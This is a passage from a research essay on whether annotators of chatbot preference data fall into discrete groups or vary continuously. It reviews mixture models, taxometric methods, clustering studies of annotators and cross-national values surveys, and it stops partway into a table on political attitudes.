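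A psychologist who explains a set of correlations by a single continuous trait hasn't ruled out two classes, because both can produce the same correlations. For example, half the annotators in one population could have a taste of +1 and half −1, while tastes in another population follow a standard normal distribution. Tastes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both populations, so the ratings have the same averages, variances and correlations.

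The two populations differ in their higher moments. The average of θ⁴ is 1 for the two classes and 3 for the normal distribution, so the average product of four different ratings is three times as large if taste is normally distributed. Fitting models to the whole distribution of ratings uses this information. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) shows that if the data come from a single normally distributed trait, a two-class model fitted this way gets the variances right but underestimates the covariances.

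Choices between two responses preserve much less of the difference. Suppose annotators judge four pairs like the two necklace responses. An even spread of tastes can again produce the same frequencies of single answers, and of combinations of two answers, as two camps whose members pick their favoured length 86% of the time. The populations differ only in longer patterns. All four answers favour the same length for 54.7% of annotators in the camps and 56.0% in the spread. With 1,000 annotators, the standard error of such a percentage is about 1.6 points, so this difference would be easy to miss.

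### When two groups show two peaks

Real groups often overlap too much to leave a gap in a plot of people's scores. If two equally large groups have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the combined distribution has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

This is because, with means at +m and −m and a standard deviation of 1, the curvature of the combined distribution at the midpoint is proportional to m² − 1. If m is less than 1, the curvature is negative and the midpoint is the top of a single hump. If m is greater than 1, the midpoint is a dip between two peaks.

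Measurement error increases the standard deviation. With 15 labels per person, the two camps with weights of +0.5 and −0.5 were only 1.9 standard errors apart, so their scores formed a single peak. With 60 labels, they were 3.8 standard errors apart and formed two peaks. A single peak, such as the one in the survey that accompanied Community Alignment, is therefore weak evidence against groups unless the scores are precise.

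Two peaks don't prove that there are groups either. Opinions can be polarised and still vary continuously, with fewer people in the middle but no gap. People may also favour the ends of a rating slider.

### Spurious classes from skewed data

Mixture models can detect groups that overlap too much to show two peaks, but only by assuming a shape for each group. If that assumption is wrong, the model may add extra classes to fit the data. For example, most annotators might rate a request as nearly harmless, while a long tail of others give it higher ratings. Two normal curves, a narrow one for the bulk and a wide one for the tail, would fit these ratings much better than one, even if the annotators form a single group.

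In simulations with a single skewed group, the usual criteria for choosing the number of classes can favour several. When they do, the estimates within each class are mostly meaningless. Relationships between class membership and other variables, such as age, may also be spurious, and real ones may disappear. *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling* reports that spurious classes tend to be very small. Small classes are therefore suspect, but one could still be real, such as a religious minority among annotators.

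A dispute about personality types shows how hard this problem is to avoid. In 2018, Martin Gerlach and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to questionnaire scores on five personality traits from more than 1.5 million people. They recognised that most of the resulting clusters were spurious and kept only those that stood out against randomised data. This left four types: average, reserved, self-centred and role model. Critics replied that these types were neither robust nor exhaustive, and that a single skewed distribution could produce similar clusters. Even if the four clusters are real, they are regions where people are more common than expected, with many people in between, so a developer could not use them to assign every annotator to a type.

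### Differences of degree within a class

Factor mixture models, which Borsboom and colleagues discuss as a way to combine kinds and continua, let members of the same class differ by degree. In the formula above, a person in class k would have a taste θ drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation s_k. The model reduces to a latent class model if every s_k is zero, and to an ordinary continuous trait if there is only one class. It could treat a religious community as one class even though its members vary in strictness. But because it assumes a normal distribution within each class, skewed data can still produce extra classes.

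When classes can contain differences of degree, the distinction between categories and dimensions is itself a matter of degree. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, propose that groups are category-like to the extent that their members are alike and the groups differ qualitatively, and dimension-like if their members vary and the groups differ only in quantity. By this standard, annotators who want responses of 50, 150 and 300 words would fall in three regions of one dimension, even if a latent class model separated them neatly.

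### Taxometric analysis step by step

The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl suspected that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a real category. To test this, Meehl and colleagues developed taxometric analysis, a family of procedures that look for signs of a boundary between two groups. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, describe the most popular procedures. One of the simplest is "mean above minus below a cut", or MAMBAC. It needs at least two indicators, which are separate measurements of the same trait. For annotators, these might be two scores for preferring short responses, each based on a different set of pairs. MAMBAC then works as follows:

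1. Choose one indicator as the input and the other as the output.
2. Sort people by their input score.
3. Place a series of cuts along the sorted list, leaving a fixed number of people beyond the first and last cuts.
4. At each cut, calculate the average output score of the people above it and subtract the average of those below it.
5. Plot these differences against the position of the cut.

Researchers then repeat the steps with every ordered pair of indicators and usually average the curves. With four indicators, that makes 12 curves.

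The table shows the curves for two large populations, one with two equal classes and the other with a single normal trait. In both, the indicators correlate at 0.5 with each other. The cuts are in standard deviations of the input scores, and the differences are in standard deviations of the output scores.

| Position of the cut | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
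| Single normal trait | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.21 |

With two classes, the curve peaks because the middle cut separates them best. Almost nobody above a cut at +2 belongs to the lower class, but the people below it are a nearly even mixture of both classes. Moving the cut further out doesn't help, because within a class, a higher input score doesn't predict a higher output score. If the trait is continuous, higher input scores do predict higher output scores, so people above an extreme cut also have extreme output scores and the curve is bowl-shaped.

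A small class at the upper end of the scale moves the peak to the right, but a skewed continuous trait can also raise one end of the curve. Early researchers judged their curves by eye, comparing them with idealised examples from normally distributed data. According to Ruscio and Wang, this left a lot of room for confirmation bias.

### The comparison curve fit index

The modern approach is to compare the curve with simulations that resemble the actual data. Researchers create two artificial populations, one with two categories and one with continuous variation. Both reproduce the distribution of each indicator and the correlations between them. The researchers then draw many samples from each population, run MAMBAC on all of them, and average the curves. Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*,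 give the formula for the distance between the real curve and the average categorical curve:

D_cat = √(Σ (y_data − y_cat)² / N)

Here N is the number of points on the curve, and y_data and y_cat are its heights in the real and simulated data. D_dim is the same distance for the continuous population. The comparison curve fit index is

CCFI = D_dim / (D_dim + D_cat)

If the real curve is 0.02 from the categorical curve and 0.06 from the continuous one, the index is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, which favours categories. The index runs from 0, the strongest support for continuous variation, to 1, the strongest support for categories. Researchers commonly treat values between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous, but Stamovlasis and colleagues recommend a more cautious range of 0.4 to 0.6. Both artificial populations are as skewed as the real data, so skew alone should no longer look like a category.

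Researchers usually average the index over MAMBAC and two other procedures. MAXEIG tests whether the indicators are most strongly related in some middle range where two groups would mix, and L-Mode tests whether an overall score has two peaks. Kliem, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, cite a simulation study in which the averaged index identified the true structure 98% of the time. Their own study covered 36,630 German ninth-graders. Simulating categorical data requires assuming what share of people belong to the supposed category, so they repeated the analysis for shares from 2.5% to 97.5%. The average index was 0.31 for one set of diagnostic criteria and 0.18 for another, so gaming problems appear to vary continuously, with no natural point at which a disorder begins.

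Taxometrics and latent class analysis can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Stamovlasis and colleagues tested what Greek schoolchildren understood about the structure of matter and the shape of the Earth. Latent class analysis divided the children into low and high achievers, with an intermediate class in two of the three tests, but the taxometric results were ambiguous. A latent class model would also divide a continuous range of ability in this way.

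### Five findings of continuity for each category

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that had used the index. Of these findings, 75.7% supported continuous variation, 16.7% supported categories and 7.6% were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. None of the 17 subject areas clearly favoured categories. The average was 0.42 for mental disorders and 0.36 for normal variation in traits such as personality, but the difference was not significant.

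They also compared these results with 185 findings from studies that had not used the index, and 57.8% of those findings supported categories. After allowing for differences in subject, studies that used the index were 4.88 times as likely to find continuous variation. The index may not explain all of this difference, because an earlier review had found that studies using it also tended to have larger samples and better indicators. That review, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011), estimated that the true share of categories was about 14%, although the original studies had reported 38.9%.

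These percentages describe only the traits that researchers chose to test, and they probably chose many of them because they suspected a category. A random selection of psychological traits might include even fewer categories. The method can still detect categories, since one study in the 2020 meta-analysis concluded that hand preference is discrete. The meta-analysis also named six psychological variables as the most plausible categories, including problem gambling, alcohol use disorder and autism.

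### Categories created by recruitment

The case that autism is a category has since become weaker. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment in *Categories or dimensions?* (October 2026). All five studies of ADHD as a disorder found continuous variation, as did both studies of language impairment. The four studies that tested whether autism is a category found that it is in most of their analyses, but all four showed some sign of merging people recruited in different ways, such as patients and members of the public.

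Such merging can create a gap that the population doesn't have, because it leaves out many of the people in between. Across all 14 studies, 20 of 31 analyses with known or suspected merging supported categories (65%), compared with 8 of 54 analyses without it (15%).

Toffalini and colleagues simulated a normally distributed trait and three indicators that measured it well. They assumed that the top 1% of people receive a diagnosis, and in each of 1,000 runs they combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 people with a diagnosis. The median index was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, so every run would have led a researcher to report a category that did not exist. BIC also strongly favoured a mixture of two normal distributions over a single normal distribution.

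When Toffalini and colleagues instead drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median index was 0.47, and 95% of runs fell between 0.40 and 0.58. The index was therefore often inconclusive even with an unbiased sample and a perfectly continuous trait, a much weaker result than 98% accuracy. They suspect that the indicators were too strongly correlated within the diagnosed and undiagnosed groups, which violates a requirement of the method. They say this may be unavoidable if a trait is continuous, because indicators that separate people well must also be correlated with each other. BIC did better here and favoured a single distribution, but the simulated trait was exactly normal, as the mixture model assumes.

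A developer could easily make the same mistake with annotators. If they recruit strict followers of a religion and people with no religion, but few people in between, they may find two groups even if religious strictness varies smoothly in the population. Preference datasets often combine samples from several countries, which raises a similar question about typologies that sort nations by their values. Groups that result from recruitment may still be useful if the chatbot's users come from the same populations in the same proportions, but they would be a poor guide to the kinds of users who weren't recruited.

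### From traits to judgements of AI responses

The record on traits and disorders should make us sceptical of claims to have found types of annotator from a clustering algorithm alone. It is weaker evidence on whether such types exist, because few of the traits studied are values. None of the 17 subject areas in the 2020 meta-analysis covers moral or political attitudes as such. The closest is a mixed area that includes explicit prejudice, religious fundamentalism, interest in science and vocational calling. Haslam and colleagues found strong evidence for continuous variation in that area. A 2010 study found evidence that explicit prejudice varies continuously, and a 2017 study tested religious fundamentalism among young people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

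These attitudes resemble what annotators bring to a controversial question more than symptoms of depression do. But each study measured the strength of only one attitude, and people who hold a religious belief with different strengths can still agree on what the religion forbids. A test of fundamentalism might therefore find a continuum where a test of dietary rules would find separate groups.

Ruscio and Wang explain that a trait may vary continuously if several factors combine to produce it, whereas a category requires something like a single decisive cause or a threshold. A taste for short answers plausibly depends on many small influences, as depression does, while the rules of a religion or profession could be a decisive cause of some judgements. So the psychometric evidence probably applies better to matters of style than to judgements that follow from a rule.

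Annotators might also form groups that differ in their combination of tastes. One group might like brevity in practical advice and detail in moral advice, and another the reverse. Taxometrics is less suited to finding such groups, because its indicators are supposed to measure the same thing. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (2025) illustrates this problem with data on students' goals. Each of three kinds of goal looked continuous, with average indices between 0.24 and 0.28. When the researchers analysed all three together, the average rose to 0.37, the procedures disagreed, and the researchers judged the structure ambiguous. A similar result for annotators' values might mean only that the test had mixed several dimensions.

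Current preference datasets may not meet the requirements for a taxometric test. Two of the usual requirements, according to Kliem and colleagues, are that the supposed groups differ by more than 1.25 standard deviations on every indicator and that the indicators have an average correlation above 0.30. If most disagreement is noise, the indicators will not correlate strongly enough. In Community Alignment, where personal terms added nothing to the accuracy of Reward Basis Decomposition, two halves of a person's labels might correlate very little once the shared preferences are removed.

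Detecting even fairly distinct camps would take many labels per person. If the two camps again have weights of +0.5 and −0.5, and the responses in each pair differ by 1 unit on the relevant quality, an indicator would need about eight such pairs to meet both requirements. The three indicators for MAXEIG or L-Mode would then take 24 pairs per person. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. The median in Community Alignment was 67, which would be enough only if more than a third of those pairs tested the same quality.

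## What studies of annotators show

If annotators fall into discrete groups, a large survey of their preferences among chatbot responses should show it. Zhang and colleagues ran such a survey alongside their Community Alignment dataset, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, randomly drawn from a set of 60, and picked the best of four responses to each. Two of the responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary output of the language model Llama 3.3.

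For 70% of the requests, the opposite values came from two dimensions from cross-cultural surveys: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival values (which emphasize economic and physical security) versus self-expression values. Secular-rational and self-expression responses scored 1, balanced responses 0.5, and traditional and survival responses 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, excluding choices of the ordinary response.

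In all five countries, the scores had a single peak near the balanced point. People still differed widely, and a substantial share of each national sample fell in each of the four quadrants, including the one that combines traditional values with self-expression.

Language models covered a much narrower range than people did. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which way each answer leaned. When the models answered in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. This comparison exaggerates the difference in spread, because a model's score averages about three times as many requests as a person's and so varies less by chance, but chance doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way.

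### What seven answers can show

Each person saw 20 requests, about 14 of which concerned the two dimensions. If the researchers divided those 14 evenly between the dimensions, each score is based on about seven answers, or fewer if the person sometimes chose the ordinary response.

To see what so few answers can reveal, suppose people choose only between a secular and a traditional response, and form two equal camps. Each member of one camp picks the secular response with some probability, and each member of the other picks the traditional response with the same probability. The table shows the percentage of people who would pick the secular response 0, 1, 2 or 3 times out of seven. The percentages for 7, 6, 5 and 4 times match those for 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

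| Population | 0 times | 1 time | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 0.8% | 5.5% | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Camps pick their side 60% of the time | 1.5% | 7.4% | 16.9% | 24.2% |
| Camps pick their side 70% of the time | 4.1% | 12.5% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Camps pick their side 80% of the time | 10.5% | 18.4% | 14.0% | 7.2% |

The survey would have detected the camps in the last row, which produce two clear peaks with a dip between them. Camps whose members pick their own side 60% of the time produce a single peak in the middle, much as if there were no camps. The dip appears only when members pick their own side more than 69% of the time. If everyone had answered all 21 requests on the dimension, 61% would have been enough.

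Small groups are even easier to miss. If 10% of people picked the traditional response 90% of the time and everyone else picked at random, the scores would still have only one peak. The single peak in the survey therefore rules out large, sharply separated classes, but not weakly separated ones or a strict religious minority.

Some of the spread across the quadrants could also be chance. If everyone picked at random, a quarter of people would land in each quadrant, and 45% would pick the same side at least five times out of seven. People also saw different requests, which adds to the scatter, though the balanced option would reduce it somewhat. To find out how much of the spread is persistent, a researcher could score each person separately on two halves of their answers and check how closely the two scores agree.

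### Negatively correlated sampling

People can't show a preference for a kind of response they never see. For example, if someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss and all four replies are secular, their choice can't show that they wanted one that draws on faith.

Developers usually produce several responses by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across the models, a set of four such responses included one expressing traditional values for only 15% of requests and one expressing survival values for 30%. Increasing the randomness did not reliably raise these percentages, because it varies the wording more than the values.

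Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They asked a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction didn't mention any particular values. They then tried to steer models towards each of the four values, using requests from PRISM and four methods. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, and better with contrasting responses from one model.

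Contrast between options can also make people look more divided than they are, because someone in the middle of a scale has to pick an end if every option lies near one end or the other. It also doesn't guarantee that individual differences will be easy to learn, since personal terms did not improve Reward Basis Decomposition's results on Community Alignment.

### The silhouette score

Some researchers have looked for groups directly by running a clustering algorithm on annotators' labels. They often judge the result by its silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance from the other points in its own cluster, and b its average distance from the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

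s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point whose average distance is 2 to the other points in its own cluster and 5 to the points in the nearest other cluster has a silhouette of 0.6. A value near 0 means that the point lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative value means that it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all points, and researchers often treat 0.5 as the threshold for moderately good clusters.

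Continuous variation can pass the silhouette test. The average silhouette is 0.63 when people are spread evenly along a line that an algorithm cuts in half, and about 0.55 for a bell curve cut at its centre. In both cases, most people are much closer to their own half than to the other, even though there is no gap between the halves. The silhouette is also undefined for a single cluster, so choosing the number of clusters with the highest score always gives at least two.

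### Clusters of judgements about political bias

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, looked for groups in two datasets about news articles. In one, 784 people marked whether sentences were politically biased. In the other, 398 people said whether they agreed with statements about global warming. They trained neural networks to predict each annotator's label from the text and the annotator's identity. They then clustered the numbers that a network had computed for each label and checked the clusters against annotators' politics and education.

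When the researchers ran K-means directly on the networks' numbers, the silhouette scores were between 0.01 and 0.17, so the clusters were barely separated. The scores rose as high as 0.61 after the researchers compressed the numbers, usually to two dimensions, but the compression itself may have created some of that separation. Even 0.61 is slightly below the score for points spread evenly along a line and split in half, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the study's clusters lay in more than one dimension.

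The researchers chose the number of clusters, K, with the highest silhouette score, searching from 2 to 19. In 18 of their 36 K-means analyses the best value was 19, the largest they allowed, so they might well have chosen a larger K if they had searched further. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that sets the number of clusters itself, produced anywhere from 3 to 862 clusters in the data on political bias, depending on the network and the compression. If the data contained a few distinct groups, the methods should have agreed more closely.

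Some clusters were recognisably political. In one, 66% of the labels came from Republicans, who made up 21% of the annotators in the global warming data. But each point is one person's judgement of one text, so the same person can appear in several clusters. Like MiCRo's reward functions, the clusters are classes of judgements rather than kinds of people. Vitsakis and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have used annotators' identities as a shortcut, and found that some clusters formed mainly around individual annotators or similar sentences.

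The study offers no evidence that the clusters improve prediction. Its best networks predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 0.72 for political bias and 0.65 for global warming (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). But the researchers trained these networks before forming any clusters.

### Three clusters along a yes rate

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case of clustering people. It uses a dataset in which 348 people each judged whether about 57 English tweets were sexist. The paper describes each annotator by three numbers: how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they divided their answers between yes and no. The last number adds no information because it follows from the yes rate.

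K-means gave the highest silhouette score, 0.43, with three clusters. Annotators in those clusters called an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist, so the clusters mainly separate annotators by how often they call tweets sexist.

Cutting a single bell curve into slices would give much the same result. The clusters' sizes, averages and spreads imply that yes rates across all 348 annotators had a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The last column of the table shows a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, cut into slices the same sizes as the clusters.

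| Cluster | Share of annotators | Mean yes rate | Mean yes rate in a slice of a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 64% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| High | 14% | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The match shows that finding three clusters isn't evidence against continuous variation in yes rates, though it doesn't prove that they vary continuously. The other difference between the clusters was that members of the high cluster agreed with the majority 72% of the time, compared with 87% in the other two.

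For a similar set of 390 Spanish-speaking annotators, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters. Mohammadi and colleagues used three because one of the two clusters contained people with yes rates from 7% to 89%. Three clusters also matched the English model. This choice is sensible for a developer who wants each model to represent people with similar yes rates, but it means the system's purpose partly determined the number of clusters.

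The annotators' yes rates seem to reflect stable differences between them. If every annotator had the same 42% chance of saying yes to a tweet, the standard deviation of their yes rates would have been about 0.07 rather than 0.16. Some of the extra variation arises because annotators saw different tweets, as each tweet went to only six people. The rest probably comes from differences in strictness, which would largely cancel out if the same people compared two responses.

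To test whether clusters helped, the researchers fine-tuned a language model for each one. These models predicted their cluster's majority label with an average F1 score of 79.7 out of 100. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 59.7, or 63.4 when its instructions described the cluster. The researchers didn't compare their models with one fine-tuned on everyone's labels, so most of the gain could come from fine-tuning rather than clustering. The majority labels are also not very reliable, because many tweets had only one annotator from the low or high cluster, and that person's answer counted as the majority.

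The experiment also showed that training can exaggerate the differences between groups. When the researchers trained each model further on only the tweets where the clusters disagreed, the low cluster's model labeled 1.5% of tweets "yes" and the high cluster's labeled 95.3% "yes". Adding tweets where the clusters agreed brought the rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%. A developer who saw only the models trained on disagreements could easily conclude that the annotators formed opposing groups.

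### When the number of labels sets K

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cluster annotators by how often they agree. Their method works as follows:

1. For each pair of annotators, find the texts that both labelled and calculate how well their labels agree.
2. Turn agreement into distance, so that people who agree more are closer together.
3. Set K to the smallest number of labels on any text.
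4. Run K-means, and combine the labels within each cluster by majority vote.

The rule for K keeps the number of models small, and an odd K reduces ties when the clusters' models vote on a final answer. But the rule does not depend on how many kinds of annotator there are. With five labels per text instead of three, it would have divided the same people into five clusters. In datasets where the same few people labelled every text, each annotator counts as a cluster.

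The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, but only 15 had enough annotators to cluster. In those 15, models trained on clusters of annotators had an average F1 score of 61.4 when their predictions on each text were combined by vote. Models trained on individual annotators scored 51.8, and a single model trained on majority labels scored 52.7.

These gains could have causes other than shared perspectives. An individual annotator may have labelled too few texts to train a good model. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, for example, one person labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676. Clusters combine several people's labels, so their models have more training data. Random groups of the same size would have the same advantage, so comparing clusters with random groups would show how much the agreement between members matters.

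The single model also seems to have failed on some datasets. On three of the 15, it scores within 0.2 points of what it would get by giving every text the most common label. Without those three, the clusters' average advantage over the single model falls from 8.7 points to 4.3.

Belay and colleagues scored every method by how well it predicted the majority label. Their results suggest that clustering can predict the majority's view well, but they don't show that it can predict what an individual would say, which a model of different perspectives needs to do.

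### Annotators as points on a map

In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) gave each annotator a position in a continuous space. A network learned this position as a list of numbers and added it to the numbers representing the text. Compared with a model trained on majority labels, this raised the average F1 score for individual annotators from 66.8 to 69.7 on offensive tweets, from 58.6 to 59.7 on irony and from 68.6 to 71.1 on toxicity. The alternative of training a separate output layer for each annotator worked badly for those who had labelled few examples.

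To interpret annotators' positions, Mokhberian and colleagues added some artificial annotators who always gave the majority label and some who never did. The two kinds ended up far apart, and real annotators' positions also varied with how often they agreed with the majority. This variation is one of degree, and it may partly reflect carelessness, since people who answer at random also disagree with the majority more often.

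A similar method did produce clusters in *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested two ways of representing annotators. One learned a separate position for each person. The other assigned numbers to each possible label and averaged them over the labels a person had given. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 63% to 68% with the averages and to 70% with the separate positions.

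Deng and colleagues report that the averages form clusters of annotators with similar behaviour. But these averages depend only on how often a person uses each label, not on which texts they apply it to. Two people who each call half the texts offensive have the same average even if they never agree on a single text. People in the same cluster therefore have similar labelling habits, as in the clusters of yes rates in the sexism study, but don't necessarily share a point of view.

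### Whether demographics explain individual labels

A developer could group annotators by age, gender, race or education instead of clustering them, which would be reasonable if those characteristics predicted how people label. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five tasks in which more than 2,600 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone or from the text plus the annotator's demographics, an arbitrary identification number, or both.

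For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions a little. Each annotator's identification number improved them much more, and using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. The number also helped the model predict the distribution of ratings on texts that people disagreed about. Because the number is arbitrary, it can help only by letting the model learn how each annotator rates, so these annotators differ in persistent ways.

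For new annotators, adding demographics to the text barely improved the model's predictions. Demographics should have helped more if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate politeness, so Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that it had instead used them to recognise individuals. For example, if a dataset contains only one Asian man in his late thirties with a graduate degree, that description is enough to identify him. To check, they compared people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique with people who had one of the most common combinations. Demographics helped the model most for people with unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for the others.

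For sexism labels, Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found no significant association between their English clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. They also cite their own earlier work, in which demographics explained only about 8% of the variance in such labels. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, which found that demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotators' identification numbers did.

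These results are evidence against using demographic groups as a substitute for latent classes, but not against latent classes themselves, because annotators might fall into distinct groups that cut across age, gender, race and education. The gain from identification numbers doesn't show whether the variation is discrete or continuous either, because both a class and a position on a continuum would help to predict a person's ratings. Some of that gain probably comes from habits such as avoiding the ends of the rating scale.

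The safety ratings come from DICES-350, which is better suited than most datasets to looking for groups. After its creators removed unreliable annotators, 104 remained, all of whom had rated the same 350 conversations between people and chatbots. Disagreement within demographic groups can therefore be compared directly with disagreement between them. If race mattered a great deal, for instance, two people of the same race would disagree about a conversation much less often than two people of different races. Combinations of characteristics are harder to study because only six annotators share the most common one.

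With 350 ratings per person, chance also has much less effect on each person's score. For someone who calls half the conversations unsafe, the standard error of that rate is under 3 percentage points, compared with 19 points for a score based on seven answers. Large groups with clearly different standards of safety would therefore appear as separate peaks in the distribution of scores. A group that made up 5% of the population would still be hard to find, since it would have only about five members in the sample.

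All the annotators in these five tasks were from the United States, so the results can't show whether people's labels depend on the country they live in.

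## What cross-cultural values surveys show

A developer with users in many countries might treat each nationality as a group, but few preference datasets have enough annotators per country to test whether nationalities form distinct groups. Social scientists, however, have surveyed people's values around the world for decades. These surveys are indirect evidence about annotators because they record what people say matters to them, not which chatbot response they would choose. But their samples are far larger and usually represent whole national populations.

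### How the surveys measure values

The World Values Survey (WVS) has interviewed adults in waves since 1981, and the seventh ran from 2017 to 2022. Its questions include whether hell exists, whether abortion is ever justifiable, and whether freedom matters more than security, all of which Johnson (2026) put to a language model in *Measuring the Machine*.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a more systematic instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The short version in the European Social Survey describes 21 people who each care about something different, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale. The ratings yield scores for ten values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change (independence, novelty and pleasure) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity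 and tradition), and self-transcendence (concern for others) lies opposite self-enhancement (success and power). Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum because neighbouring values overlap in meaning, but people could still cluster at a few points on it.

Some respondents rate nearly every portrait highly. To correct for this, Schwartz subtracts each person's average rating from each of their 21 ratings. Someone who rates tradition at 5 and averages 4 overall gets a score of +1, as does someone who rates it at 4 and averages 3.

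### Dimensions built from national averages

The best-known summary of WVS data is the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on the two dimensions from the Community Alignment survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. Inglehart and Baker (2000) derived them in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* by averaging the answers to ten questions within each country and running a factor analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the answers that account for most of the correlations between them. Countries where people considered God very important also tended to have more national pride, respect for authority and opposition to abortion, and these answers formed the first dimension. The second combined distrust of others, unhappiness, disapproval of homosexuality and a priority on economic and physical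 security.

Correlations between national averages can be much stronger than correlations between individuals' answers. Suppose that 20% of the variance in answers to each of two questions lies between countries, that the national averages correlate perfectly, and that the answers are uncorrelated within each country. The correlation across everyone in the survey is then only 0.2 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0). Inglehart and Baker found the same two dimensions in individuals' answers, but the correlations were weaker.

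Mapping national averages can also make nations look like separate kinds of people. Inglehart and Welzel argued in 2010 that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, dispute this for Europe, where national averages on Schwartz's dimensions are much less than two within-country standard deviations apart. Minkov and Hofstede defended the idea of national cultures in 2012 by showing that regions often cluster with the rest of their own country. But they clustered regional averages, which, like national averages, hide differences between individuals.

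### The share of variance between countries

A more direct measure is the share of all variation in a value that lies between countries:

share between countries = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

Here V_between is the variance of the national averages and V_within is the variance of individuals around their own country's average. If the standard deviation is 0.5 across national averages and 1 among individuals within each country, the between-country share of the variance is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%.

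A country one standard deviation above the typical national average and another one standard deviation below it would be far apart on a map of national averages, with a gap of 1 point. Yet if values follow a bell curve in each country, a random person from the lower country would outscore a random person from the higher one 24% of the time. The combined population of two equally large countries would have two peaks only if their averages were more than 2 points apart, and over half of its variance would then lie between the countries.

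Differences between countries usually account for well below half of the variation in people's values. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. Across all three datasets, they found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People everywhere gave high importance to autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that people within a country share and that distinguishes their country from others.

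Countries differ more on specific moral questions than on broad priorities. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, differences between countries accounted for about 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% in answers about religion, compared with 13% for the economy and 9% for science and technology. A chatbot's answers about sex or religion are therefore more likely to divide annotators by country than its answers about physics.

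*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of work-related values that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which covers attitudes such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. About 80% of the variation was within countries. The data points were sample averages, such as the average for the managers or students in one study, so this figure leaves out differences between people in the same sample. Including those would reduce the countries' share further. But samples from the same country also differed in age and occupation, and the researchers merged some countries into regions. Both make countries look more varied internally than they would in matched national samples.

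Hofstede reported that country explained only 4.2% of the variance in survey responses. Such figures are low partly because single answers contain measurement error, which adds to the differences between individuals but largely cancels out in a national average.

The largest study to correct for this is *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026). The researchers combined nine international survey programmes with 23 national election studies and placed 1.14 million people on four political dimensions. They removed error, which accounted for 35 to 40% of the raw variance within countries, and disagreement between different surveys of the same country.

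| Dimension | Share between countries, raw | Share between countries, corrected |
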